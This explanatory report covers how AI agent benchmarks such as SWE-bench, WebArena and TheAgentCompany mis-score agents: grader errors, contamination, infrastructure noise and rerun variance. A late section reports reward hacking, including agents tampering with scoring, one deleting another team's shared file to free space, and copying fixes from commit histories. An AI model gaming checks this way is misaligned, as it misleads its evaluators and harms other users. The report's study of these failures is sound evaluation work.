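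The two averages can be used together to estimate how close Gemini came to finishing the tasks it failed. A completed task adds 1 to both totals, so the nine-point difference between the averages comes entirely from the 122 failed tasks. Those tasks had an average partial score of about 0.13, or 26% of the available points, so a typical failure was far from complete.

Partial credit can also change how models rank. On the 70 tasks that involve ownCloud, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed nine and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eight, but Claude had the higher partial score, 24.0% against 22.4%.

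Gemini's results varied widely by type of work:

| Type of work | Tasks | Completed | Success rate | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project management | 28 | 11 | 39.3% | 52.6% |
| Software engineering | 69 | 26 | 37.7% | 45.1% |
| Human resources | 29 | 10 | 34.5% | 45.0% |
| Data science | 14 | 2 | 14.3% | 20.1% |
| Administration | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 19.2% |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 20.2% |
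| Finance | 12 | 1 | 8.3% | 21.6% |

Success rates were much higher in coding than in administration and finance, although many people would find the coding harder. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on programming, partly because of benchmarks such as SWE-bench, and that models can learn from plenty of public code. Companies keep their administrative and financial records private. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for project management and human resources, where Gemini did about as well as in software engineering. The lowest-scoring categories also contain few tasks, and one more success in finance would have doubled the success rate there.

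Part of the difficulty may come from the software that office workers use. Gemini completed 41.2% of the tasks involving Plane but only 12.9% of those involving ownCloud, whose browser-based office programs have complicated pages and a welcome pop-up that some agents couldn't close. Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) tested this indirectly in *TheMCPCompany* by adapting the tasks so that agents could call functions, for example to merge a code change or send a message, instead of clicking through web pages. For ownCloud, they provided basic file operations, which let the agent download a spreadsheet and edit it with Python.

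Across six models, including GPT-5, agents that received exactly the functions they needed scored 13.79 points higher on average than agents using a text-based browser. Agents that had to search for the right functions among more than 18,000 still scored 5.39 points higher. Some agents therefore failed tasks on the original benchmark because they couldn't operate the website, even though they could do the underlying work. An employer whose software offers such functions would learn little from the 30.3% score about whether agents could do the work using them.

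Esfandiarpoor and colleagues changed both the instructions and the graders, so their results aren't comparable with those in the 2025 table. Well-documented scores for 2026 models on the original 175 tasks are hard to find. The 30.3% score dates from early 2025, and agents have since improved on SWE-bench and WebArena, so it is a poor guide to what current agents could do in the same simulated office.

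### What the benchmarks report besides success

WebArena and TheAgentCompany both publish a success rate, but they differ in what they put next to it:

| | WebArena | TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 812, from 241 templates | 175, each created separately |
| Time a person needs | 110 seconds on average | 10 minutes to several hours |
| Human success rate | 78.24% | Not measured |
| Result for each task | Pass or fail | Pass or fail, and a partial score |
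| Breakdown of results | Possible and impossible tasks | Services and types of work |
| Effort in the main results table | None | Average steps and cost |

TheAgentCompany's score is harder to interpret because the benchmark has no human success rate for comparison. Xu and colleagues had people complete every task to check that it was feasible, but they couldn't afford to recruit enough professionals to measure a success rate. It is therefore unclear how far above 30.3% a competent employee would score. Some of the human resources and administrative tasks contain deliberate traps that could catch a person too.

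TheAgentCompany reports much more about effort. Its main table gives the average number of steps and the average price of the model calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed about 27 steps and $4.20 per task. Summaries of the results rarely include these figures with the success rate. The paper's abstract mentions only that the best agent completed 30% of the tasks, and Kerboua and colleagues' short description of the benchmark includes the partial scores but leaves out the steps and the cost.

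WebArena-Pro's grading is closer to TheAgentCompany's. Each task has a list of criteria, some about the outcome and some about what the agent did along the way. In one task, the agent has to read a project's chat history and create a file recording that a client meeting has moved to next Thursday. The grader checks that the file exists and records the new date, and that the agent opened the chat. The agent must meet every criterion to succeed, and failing one also fails any later ones that depend on it. An agent that creates the right file without opening the chat therefore fails the task, even though it would pass a check of the end state alone.

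## What makes these environments complex and unpredictable?

An environment can be hard to work in because it is complex or because it is unpredictable. A complex environment requires many steps, shows the agent only part of its state at a time, offers many possible actions, or spreads the work over several applications. In an unpredictable environment, the same action can produce different results at different times. Chess is complex but entirely predictable, for example, and a coin toss is the reverse. If an agent fails because a task is too complex, a better agent would probably have succeeded, but a failure caused by a slow server is weak evidence about the agent.

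Zhou and colleagues describe WebArena in a way that makes the distinction precise. At step t, a website is in a state s_t, which includes everything in its database, and the agent takes an action a_t. The next state is

s_(t+1) = T(s_t, a_t)

where T is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. But the agent doesn't see the state. It sees an observation, such as the part of one page that fits in the browser window, and two different states can look identical. A click on "Submit" might work in one and fail in the other because the login has expired. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, name authentication, session history, delayed updates and changes by other services as things that can alter the effect of the same web action. A complex but deterministic website can therefore seem unpredictable to an agent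 that sees too little of it.

### The three benchmarks compared

| | SWE-bench | WebArena | TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Up to 250 in one common set-up | Up to 30 in the 2023 experiments | About 27 on average for the best 2025 agent |
| View at each step | Output of the last command | One page, or part of it | One page, or the output of a command |
| Actions | Any shell command | A dozen browser actions, on any element of a page | Shell commands, Python and browser actions |
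| Applications | One repository | One or more of six websites | Four company websites and the agent's own computer |
| Same action, same state | Almost always the same reply | The same reply | The same reply from the software, but not always from colleagues |

A code repository is complex but fairly stable. The agent has thousands of files to search and can run any command, but nobody else is editing the code. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) starts every run from the same snapshot, so a search for a function name returns the same lines each time. The exceptions mostly involve something outside the repository. For example, the 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Epoch AI leaves out typically have tests that need network access or code that doesn't work with the specified versions of other software.

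WebArena is complex because its sites hold a lot of content that is awkward to reach. The shop has about 90,000 products and the forum has 127,390 posts, which the agent has to view page by page. Some tasks also involve several sites. In one, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locate them on the map, work out an efficient route and write it into a file on GitLab. If it misses a museum on Wikipedia, the route will be wrong even if it makes no mistakes on the other two sites.

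Agents can have difficulty keeping track of their progress because many modern websites change what is on the page without changing its address. Xu and colleagues saw this problem in TheAgentCompany with the OWL RolePlay scaffold, which hands web tasks to a separate browsing agent. When that agent ran out of steps, the main agent sent it back with a revised plan, but the browsing agent often couldn't resume where it had left off.

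TheAgentCompany's simulated colleagues are less predictable than its software. An agent that asks Emily Zhou about her free days may get differently worded answers in separate runs, and the wording can affect what it does next. Xu and colleagues wanted some of this variation because real colleagues are unpredictable too. They checked all 41 tasks with simulated colleagues in an early version and found only one run in which a colleague's behaviour caused a problem, which they traced to an ambiguous role description. The check didn't measure how often harmless differences in wording changed what an agent did.

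The best-known obstacle in TheAgentCompany, ownCloud's welcome pop-up, is quite predictable, and a person would close it by clicking the "x". The OpenHands agent, which reads web pages as text, failed to do this on many tasks and never reached the documents it needed. OWL RolePlay, which looks at the page as an image, had less trouble with the pop-up but clicked the wrong element more often elsewhere.

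### The arithmetic of long tasks

One small obstacle can end a run, so long tasks are harder than their individual steps suggest. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before, and a single failure ruins the task. The probability of success is then pⁿ:

| Success per step | 27 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 25% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 76% | 37% |
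| 0.999 | 97% | 90% |

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would finish only a quarter of 27-step tasks. Raising that accuracy to 99% would triple the success rate at 27 steps and multiply it by about 60 at 100 steps.

The same formula can estimate the success rate per step from the overall score. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% of TheAgentCompany's tasks in about 27 steps each, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 95.7% per step. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 106 longer tasks across 23 business applications. Claude Opus 4.7 tied for the highest score, completing four tasks (3.8%) and averaging 175 steps per task, which corresponds to about 98.1% per step. By this rough measure, Claude Opus 4.7 made fewer than half as many mistakes per step as Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite its far lower score.

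These per-step figures are only illustrations, because real steps aren't independent. For one thing, agents can recover from failures, as the second agent did in the invoicing example when it made ten failed edits and still passed. Suppose an agent fails 5% of its steps but notices and repairs four out of five of those failures. Its effective success rate per step is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, so its chance of finishing a 27-step task rises from 25% to 76%, the same gain it would get from making one-fifth as many mistakes.

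Mistakes can also spread. One application's output is often the next one's input, so a small error can pass from a web page to a file and then to a system setting, as Dong and colleagues point out. Errors can also spread through the model's own record of the run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when they can see their earlier ones. Asking them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but that only suits tasks in which older information no longer matters. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), those experiments used simple lookups and additions, the effect did not depend on model size, and it disappeared when the models used a "thinking" mode. Spreading through the record is therefore probably less of a problem for agents that reason before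 they act, though reasoning can't undo a wrong number already in a file.

Finally, steps differ in difficulty. The text-based agent had almost no chance of closing the ownCloud pop-up, while most of its other steps may have been easy. If 26 steps succeed 99% of the time and one never does, the average success rate per step is still above 95%, but the agent will fail the task every time.

### Unpredictability from the test equipment

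Much of the unpredictability in a benchmark comes from the computers it runs on rather than from its tasks. The agent works on machines with limited memory, and its model usually runs on a remote server, which can be slow. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how computing resources affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its computing cluster.

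The cause was how the cluster enforced the memory limits. The system guarantees each container a set amount of memory and shuts the container down if it reaches a separate limit. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, so even a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The official leaderboard's provider tolerated such spikes. Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

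Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement of resource limits to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement, but the intermediate settings suggest that fewer crashes don't fully explain the gain. Up to three times the recommended resources, errors fell sharply while the success rate barely changed, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6.

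The extra memory let the agent use methods that had previously been impossible. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing several large Python libraries. With little memory, the container crashes during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other agents code the mathematics from scratch and succeed under either setting. The two settings therefore measure somewhat different abilities, since a strict limit rewards economical methods and a generous one rewards making good use of resources.

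SWE-bench was less sensitive. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each and found that five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Based on these experiments, Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

Time limits can matter even more than memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark, ran out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, though the two scaffolds ran different sets of models. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in the simpler Terminus-2 scaffold. With 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5, because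 Terminus-2 had mostly made the models slower rather than less capable. CAIS imposed a 100-minute limit when it compared the same two scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro, so speed may also explain part of the gap it found.

A slow model server can use up the agent's time. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) notes that delays, retries and software installation all count against the same time limit as the work itself. Removing the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2 raised scores by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a few tasks that kept running out of time. Anthropic has noticed that its scores vary with the time of day, probably because the servers are busier at some hours, but it hasn't measured the effect.

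An agent's changes to a WebArena site can also carry over into later tasks if the site isn't fully reset. Restarting a site from its original copy takes between a few seconds and a minute, according to Zhou and colleagues, who consider resets unnecessary for the many tasks that only read information. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) restores the sites after each round of 108 tasks, while Shi and colleagues restore SaaS-Bench's applications before every task. Less frequent resets save time, but they allow the order of the tasks to affect the results.

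Even with identical equipment and a perfect reset, the model may choose a different action. A setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses words, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. But Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores on SWE-bench Verified varied between runs even at temperature zero. In a long run, one different word in an early command can lead the agent to open a different file, after which the two runs may have little in common. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) presents a benchmark with ten fully deterministic websites, which guarantee the same replies to the same actions. It acknowledges that complete runs may still differ because of randomness in the model or changes in the service that provides it.

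### Self-hosted copies and live websites

Evaluators can remove much of the unpredictability of websites by hosting their own copies, as WebArena and TheAgentCompany do. Tests on live websites go out of date quickly. WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark, has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. By August 2026, *RMSWeb* (2026) had dropped 55 of them as outdated, even after trying to update their dates. Another 43 tasks, on the Cambridge Dictionary site, needed a separate run with different browser settings to avoid triggering the site's bot defences. A score on the remaining 588 tasks isn't directly comparable with an older score on all 643.

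Some failures on live sites also have little to do with the agent. Dong and colleagues examined 23 failed runs on AssistantBench, whose tasks require searching the open web, and judged that five had failed because the task was broken. In one, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo, then tried Google and met a CAPTCHA. They found no broken tasks among 23 failed runs on WebArena. The samples are small, but one would expect this difference because WebArena's sites don't change or block visitors.

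A self-hosted copy of a website is less realistic than the live site. Its layout never changes overnight, and no other customer buys the last item in stock, so an agent can do well on it without being able to cope with either. Shi and colleagues argue that many self-hosted benchmarks also have simpler pages and rules than real business software, and therefore make agents look better than they are. With SaaS-Bench, they try to compromise by running real open-source business applications on the evaluator's own machines, with fixed versions and data. This keeps the complexity of the software while removing most of the unpredictability. It is a sensible choice for comparing two agents, because both face the same conditions, but someone who wants to know whether an agent can book a table this week still has to test it on the live web.

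Self-hosted benchmarks also need maintenance. Terminal-Bench's tasks run in containers, but some download software or data from the internet. Buchanan and colleagues found that 12 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had developed faults because something outside the container had changed since release. They removed these external dependencies where they could and locked the rest to specific versions.

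Terminal-Bench's maintainers now treat its tasks like software, with regular updates. For version 4.0, they used Anthropic's method to choose new resource limits and gave every task eight hours. With these changes, the leading models rarely or never ran out of time. The version number shows whether old results are still usable. A change in the first digit means evaluators must rerun their agents, a change in the second means they only need to regrade the old runs, and a change in the third leaves existing scores valid.

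## Does a pass mean the task was done, and a fail that it was not?

Even with reliable equipment and a clean reset, the grader can give the wrong score. A false pass is a run that scores 1 although the agent didn't carry out the instruction, such as an incomplete repair on SWE-bench that passes the hidden tests. The grader can also give a false fail, scoring a run 0 although the agent did carry out the instruction. This would happen on WebArena's forum task if the agent posted "Is it worth owning a car in New York?"

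Errors in opposite directions can hide each other. Let q be the share of tasks that an agent really does, f the share of those that the grader wrongly fails, and g the share of the remaining tasks that it wrongly passes. Then

score = q × (1 − f) + (1 − q) × g

Suppose the grader fails 10% of the tasks an agent completes (f) and passes 15% of those it doesn't (g). An agent that completes 60% of the tasks then scores exactly 60%, although 12 of every 100 verdicts are wrong. The same grader overrates a weak agent, giving 30% to one that completes 20% of the tasks, and underrates a strong one, giving 86% to one that completes 95%. False fails matter more as agents improve, because there are fewer real failures for the grader to pass by mistake.

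A correct verdict can also mislead if the task is a poor test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates two requirements. Outcome validity means a run passes if and only if the agent did the task. Task validity means an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability under test. A task whose answer the model already knows breaks task validity, even if the grader makes no mistake.

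### Correct repairs that fail the tests

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults so serious that even a first-rate programmer would have little or no chance of passing.

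In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details of the code that the issue never mentions. In one of these tasks, a user wanted pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes, to show the types that programmers write into their code. The human-written fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports it by name. If an agent gives its own function any other name, the test file crashes on loading and the agent scores 0, even if its diagrams are correct.

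In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the issue doesn't request. For example, a SymPy programmer fixed three issues in one function in a single pull request, but the SWE-bench task describes only one of them. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the issue described and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that a strong model was failing, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the 500 tasks. The 82 it found faulty make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved all the others would score 83.6%. Claude Mythos 5 later scored 95.5%. If that figure covers all 500 tasks, the model must have passed at least about 60 of the faulty ones, so either many of them were easier than the engineers believed, or the model had information that wasn't in the issue.

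### Repairs from memory

OpenAI had evidence that models used information that wasn't in the issue. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

Contamination means that the task or its solution was in the model's training data. SWE-bench is particularly prone to it because its issues and fixes come from popular public repositories. To assess the extent of contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given the description, the human fix and the tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. A judging model rated how much task-specific detail the three models produced. Where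 the signs of contamination were strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the task identifier, produced wording from the issue about usernames that end in a line break, along with the two-line fix and its line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced word for word a comment that the human fix had deleted from the astronomy library Astropy.

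OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model had memorized, so nobody can subtract the effect from a score. It says that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but not how much more likely. The username repair is also so short that a current model could surely work it out without having memorized it. A memorized repair is still a true pass because the software now works, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a bug that no one has fixed yet. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

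### Is 70% the ceiling on SWE-bench Pro?

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it gave up on Verified, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

The audit began with an automated filter that compared the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then ran two separate reviews of these tasks. In the first, investigator agents explored each repository and ran its tests to help separate gaps in the instructions from details a programmer could infer from nearby code, and a researcher made the final judgment. In the second, five software engineers examined each task, forming their own view before they looked at the filter's analysis. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all tasks audited) and the engineers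 found 249 (34.1%). Both counts exclude any broken tasks that the filter missed.

Agents must have passed some broken tasks, because solving only the sound ones would give a score of at most around 70%. OpenAI gives 80.3% as the best score at the time, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 81.2% in September. A score of 80.3% means that the agent passed 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks were judged sound in the agent-assisted review, so at least 56 of the tasks it passed were broken. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were.

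Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks can still be passed. OpenAI's definition includes tasks whose tests check too little, which makes them easier to pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. If those tasks are counted as passable, the ceiling rises to between 75% and 77%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set, which estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That would put the ceiling at 76% to 85%, which is consistent with the results so far.

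Agents can also pass an overly strict test by guessing well. A programmer who needs a function to get an annotation might easily call it `get_annotation`, especially if nearby functions have similar names. A strong agent that studies the repository's conventions will guess right more often than a weak one, so some of these passes reflect skill.

Some passes may not reflect a repair the agent worked out itself. OpenAI tested SWE-bench Pro for contamination and found some, though it was rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. Some agents may instead have found the repair during the run. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the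 projects' commit histories.

OpenAI's audit doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the revised benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2, which suggests that faulty tasks lowered the best scores on the original more than hard tasks did. This is weak evidence, because both the model and the set of tasks changed.

By July, OpenAI had given up on two standard coding benchmarks in five months, each time after the scores had appeared in many product announcements. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail.

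### Wrong answers that pass

Both of OpenAI's audits concentrated on tasks that models were failing, so they were better placed to find false fails than false passes. The UTBoost study of 2025 looked for false passes. Zhu and colleagues report that it found agents could pass without a correct patch on 7.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite (about 23 tasks) and 5.2% of those in Verified (about 26), and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result. Five false passes are enough to account for a one-point lead on 500 tasks. These figures describe the agents and leaderboards of the time, not those of 2026.

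False passes are also possible on websites. In WebArena's task of identifying a customer from a phone number, the answer only has to contain "Sean Miller" and his email address. An agent would meet that requirement if it replied with the shop's entire customer list, or if it said the customer was *not* Sean Miller but included the address.

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist warns designers about both gaps. It covers task validity, outcome validity and the reporting of results, and it draws on problems in 17 widely used benchmarks. For tasks that change something on a site, it recommends checking both what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. A WebArena agent that posted its question in the wrong forum before posting it in the right one would fail such a check, but the actual grader lets it pass. For code, the checklist recommends having people verify the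 tests and measuring how much of the program the tests exercise.

When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks in July 2025, seven had faults in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. WebArena's text matching overstated agents' performance by 5.2%. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing a single job. An agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Using the checklist while developing CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, cut its overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points.

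A checklist can't guarantee a sound grader, because someone still has to notice each problem in a particular task. But a designer could find most of these faults before release by running an agent that does nothing, or one that lists every possible answer, and checking whether it scores above zero.

### Right answers that fail on websites

Dong and colleagues measured the opposite error in a review, published in July 2026, of 150 runs that the graders of five web and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models independently judged each run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 of those on which they agreed, without seeing the models' answers.

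They found 122 genuine failures. In 16 runs (10.7%) the agent had done the task and the grader was wrong, and in seven more the task itself was broken. The evidence for the other five was unclear. The wrong verdicts were very unevenly distributed:

| Benchmark | Recorded failures reviewed | Grader errors | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
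| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |

On WebArena, one agent correctly listed the five of a forum's top ten posts that recommended a single book, but the grader failed it. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. WorkArena's graders, which check specific fields in a company database, made no errors in the 24 sampled runs. That is encouraging for this kind of grader, but a sample this small could have missed a true error rate of about one in ten.

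In October 2026, Gan and colleagues reported running GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite in four set-ups. Each included a memory aid that recorded what the agent had learned so far, and two also included written hints about how to use the sites. People then reviewed the failures and overturned a verdict only if evidence other than the agent's own claim of success showed that it had met the requirements.

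| Set-up | Step limit | Successes, by the grader | Successes, after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory aid | 15 | 49 | 58 |
| Memory aid | 25 | 43 | 57 |
| Memory aid and hints | 15 | 49 | 61 |
| Memory aid and hints | 25 | 51 | 63 |

The review added between 9 and 14 successes, or 5 to 8 percentage points. Common causes were an answer in the wrong format, a change to the site that the grader missed, and a correct result followed by an invalid final action.

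The grader's errors didn't affect all four set-ups equally, so they also distorted the comparison. By the grader's count, the agent without hints had six fewer successes when allowed ten more steps, which might lead a developer to conclude that longer runs are harmful. After human review, the difference was a single task. At 15 steps, the grader's scores showed no benefit from the hints, while the reviewers found three extra successes. None of these differences is large enough to be conclusive.

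Both studies reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores. WebArena's text matching also produces false passes, so the benchmark could understate scores by less than the studies suggest, or even overstate them for some agents. The NEC team avoided this bias with cotomi Act by having three people check every verdict.

WebArena-Verified, which El Hattami and colleagues released in 2025, tries to repair the grader with fixed rules that can account for the kind of answer a task requires. For web tasks, Dong and colleagues list the general technique of converting equivalent answers into a standard form before comparing them. A grader that recognizes "2:58" and "2h58min" as the same duration can accept either without using a language model, and can still reject a duration that is wrong by a minute. This works well for dates, prices and names, but less well when a task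 requires a sentence or a forum post, which may have no standard form.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measured how often maintainers would reject a patch that passes the tests. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches and decided whether they would merge each one. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests.

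METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches without telling the maintainers which patches people had written. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had merged all of them years before. Reviewers evidently differ, and standards change, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were about 24 points lower than the SWE-bench scores, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR estimates that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

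Some of these were false passes in the strict sense, because the patch didn't fix the issue or broke other code. In other cases the maintainers objected to the quality of the code, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Such a patch might still satisfy the person who reported the bug. The mix of the two kinds of rejection varied by model. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, while GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

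The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems, and says the results don't show a basic limit on what agents can do. But the maintainers were lenient in ignoring the usual requirement that a pull request include tests. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. METR found weak signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but these disappeared when it considered only the leading model at each point in time.

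METR also asked maintainers to look at patches that had failed the tests. On 27 issues, they found only one where the grader had rejected a valid patch. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that most of its 138 hard tasks had faulty tests or descriptions, because OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test *could* reject a correct repair, while METR's maintainers checked whether it had. A patch that fails an unfair test may be bad for other reasons too. Maintainers who turn down a third of human repairs will also recognize fewer patches as valid. With only 27 issues, the true rate of wrongly rejected patches could still be almost one in five.

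Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, applies this stricter standard in its FrontierCode benchmark. For the newest version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for the repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A patch that misses any essential criterion scores 0, and a patch that meets them all earns credit according to the remaining criteria. The instructions are deliberately informal. If the user reports a bug in one part of the program and a similar part nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

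At its release in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%. Kimi K3 scored 17.7%, although it had solved at least 95% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The stricter criteria can't explain all of that difference, because FrontierCode's tasks are also larger and leave more for the agent to infer. The same two models were much closer on the older FrontierCode 1.1, at 54.6% and 44.2%.

FrontierCode was made by a vendor, Cognition, which has a commercial interest in the message that coding agents still need better products around them. The benchmark's criteria also reflect the preferences of particular maintainers, and METR's experiment shows how much those can vary. Still, FrontierCode's main result, like METR's, suggests that an agent can score high on hidden tests while producing many patches that a maintainer would send back.

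### Passes won by cheating

Some false passes come from reward hacking, in which the agent exploits the way a task is set up to satisfy the check while defeating the task's purpose. It might tamper with the scoring, or reach the stated goal by causing damage elsewhere. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A grader that measured only the free space would have recorded a success.

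Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. According to Faisal, the rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

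The differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be chance, but those between the better models could be chance. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

These rates don't measure how many points of a SWE-bench or WebArena score come from cheating. An agent can cheat only where the set-up leaves an opening, and some set-ups leave fewer than others. Epoch AI's set-up for SWE-bench, for example, deletes the version history. Cheating also raises a score only on tasks the agent would otherwise have failed. If an agent cheats in 10% of its runs but could have done half of those tasks honestly, its score rises by at most 5 points. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but that isn't evidence that its 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 came from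 cheating.

When an agent cheats on an ordinary benchmark, the grader records a normal pass, so someone has to examine the trajectory to find the cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that this usually means relying on human reviewers or language models, and that both can be unreliable. It instead plants known loopholes in Terminal-Bench tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted loopholes, but it can't detect an agent that finds a loophole nobody knew was there.

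## How much does the result change when the same agent tries again?

Even if the grader never made a mistake, a second run of the full benchmark would usually give the same agent a different score. The agent would fail some tasks it solved the first time and solve some it had failed. One run isn't enough to distinguish these tasks from the ones the agent always or never solves.

### Two agents that both score 70%

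Suppose evaluators run two agents ten times on each of ten tasks. Agent A solves the same seven tasks every time and never solves the other three. Agent B solves each task in seven of its ten attempts. Both have a success rate of 70%, but A's users can learn which jobs to give it, while B's users can't count on it for any job, though they can often succeed by trying again.

Two measures separate these agents. If c of m runs on a task succeeded, the estimates for that task are

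pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is 0 when b is larger than a. C(m, k) therefore counts every group of k runs that one could pick from the m. C(c, k) counts the groups in which every run succeeded, and C(m − c, k) counts those in which every run failed. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

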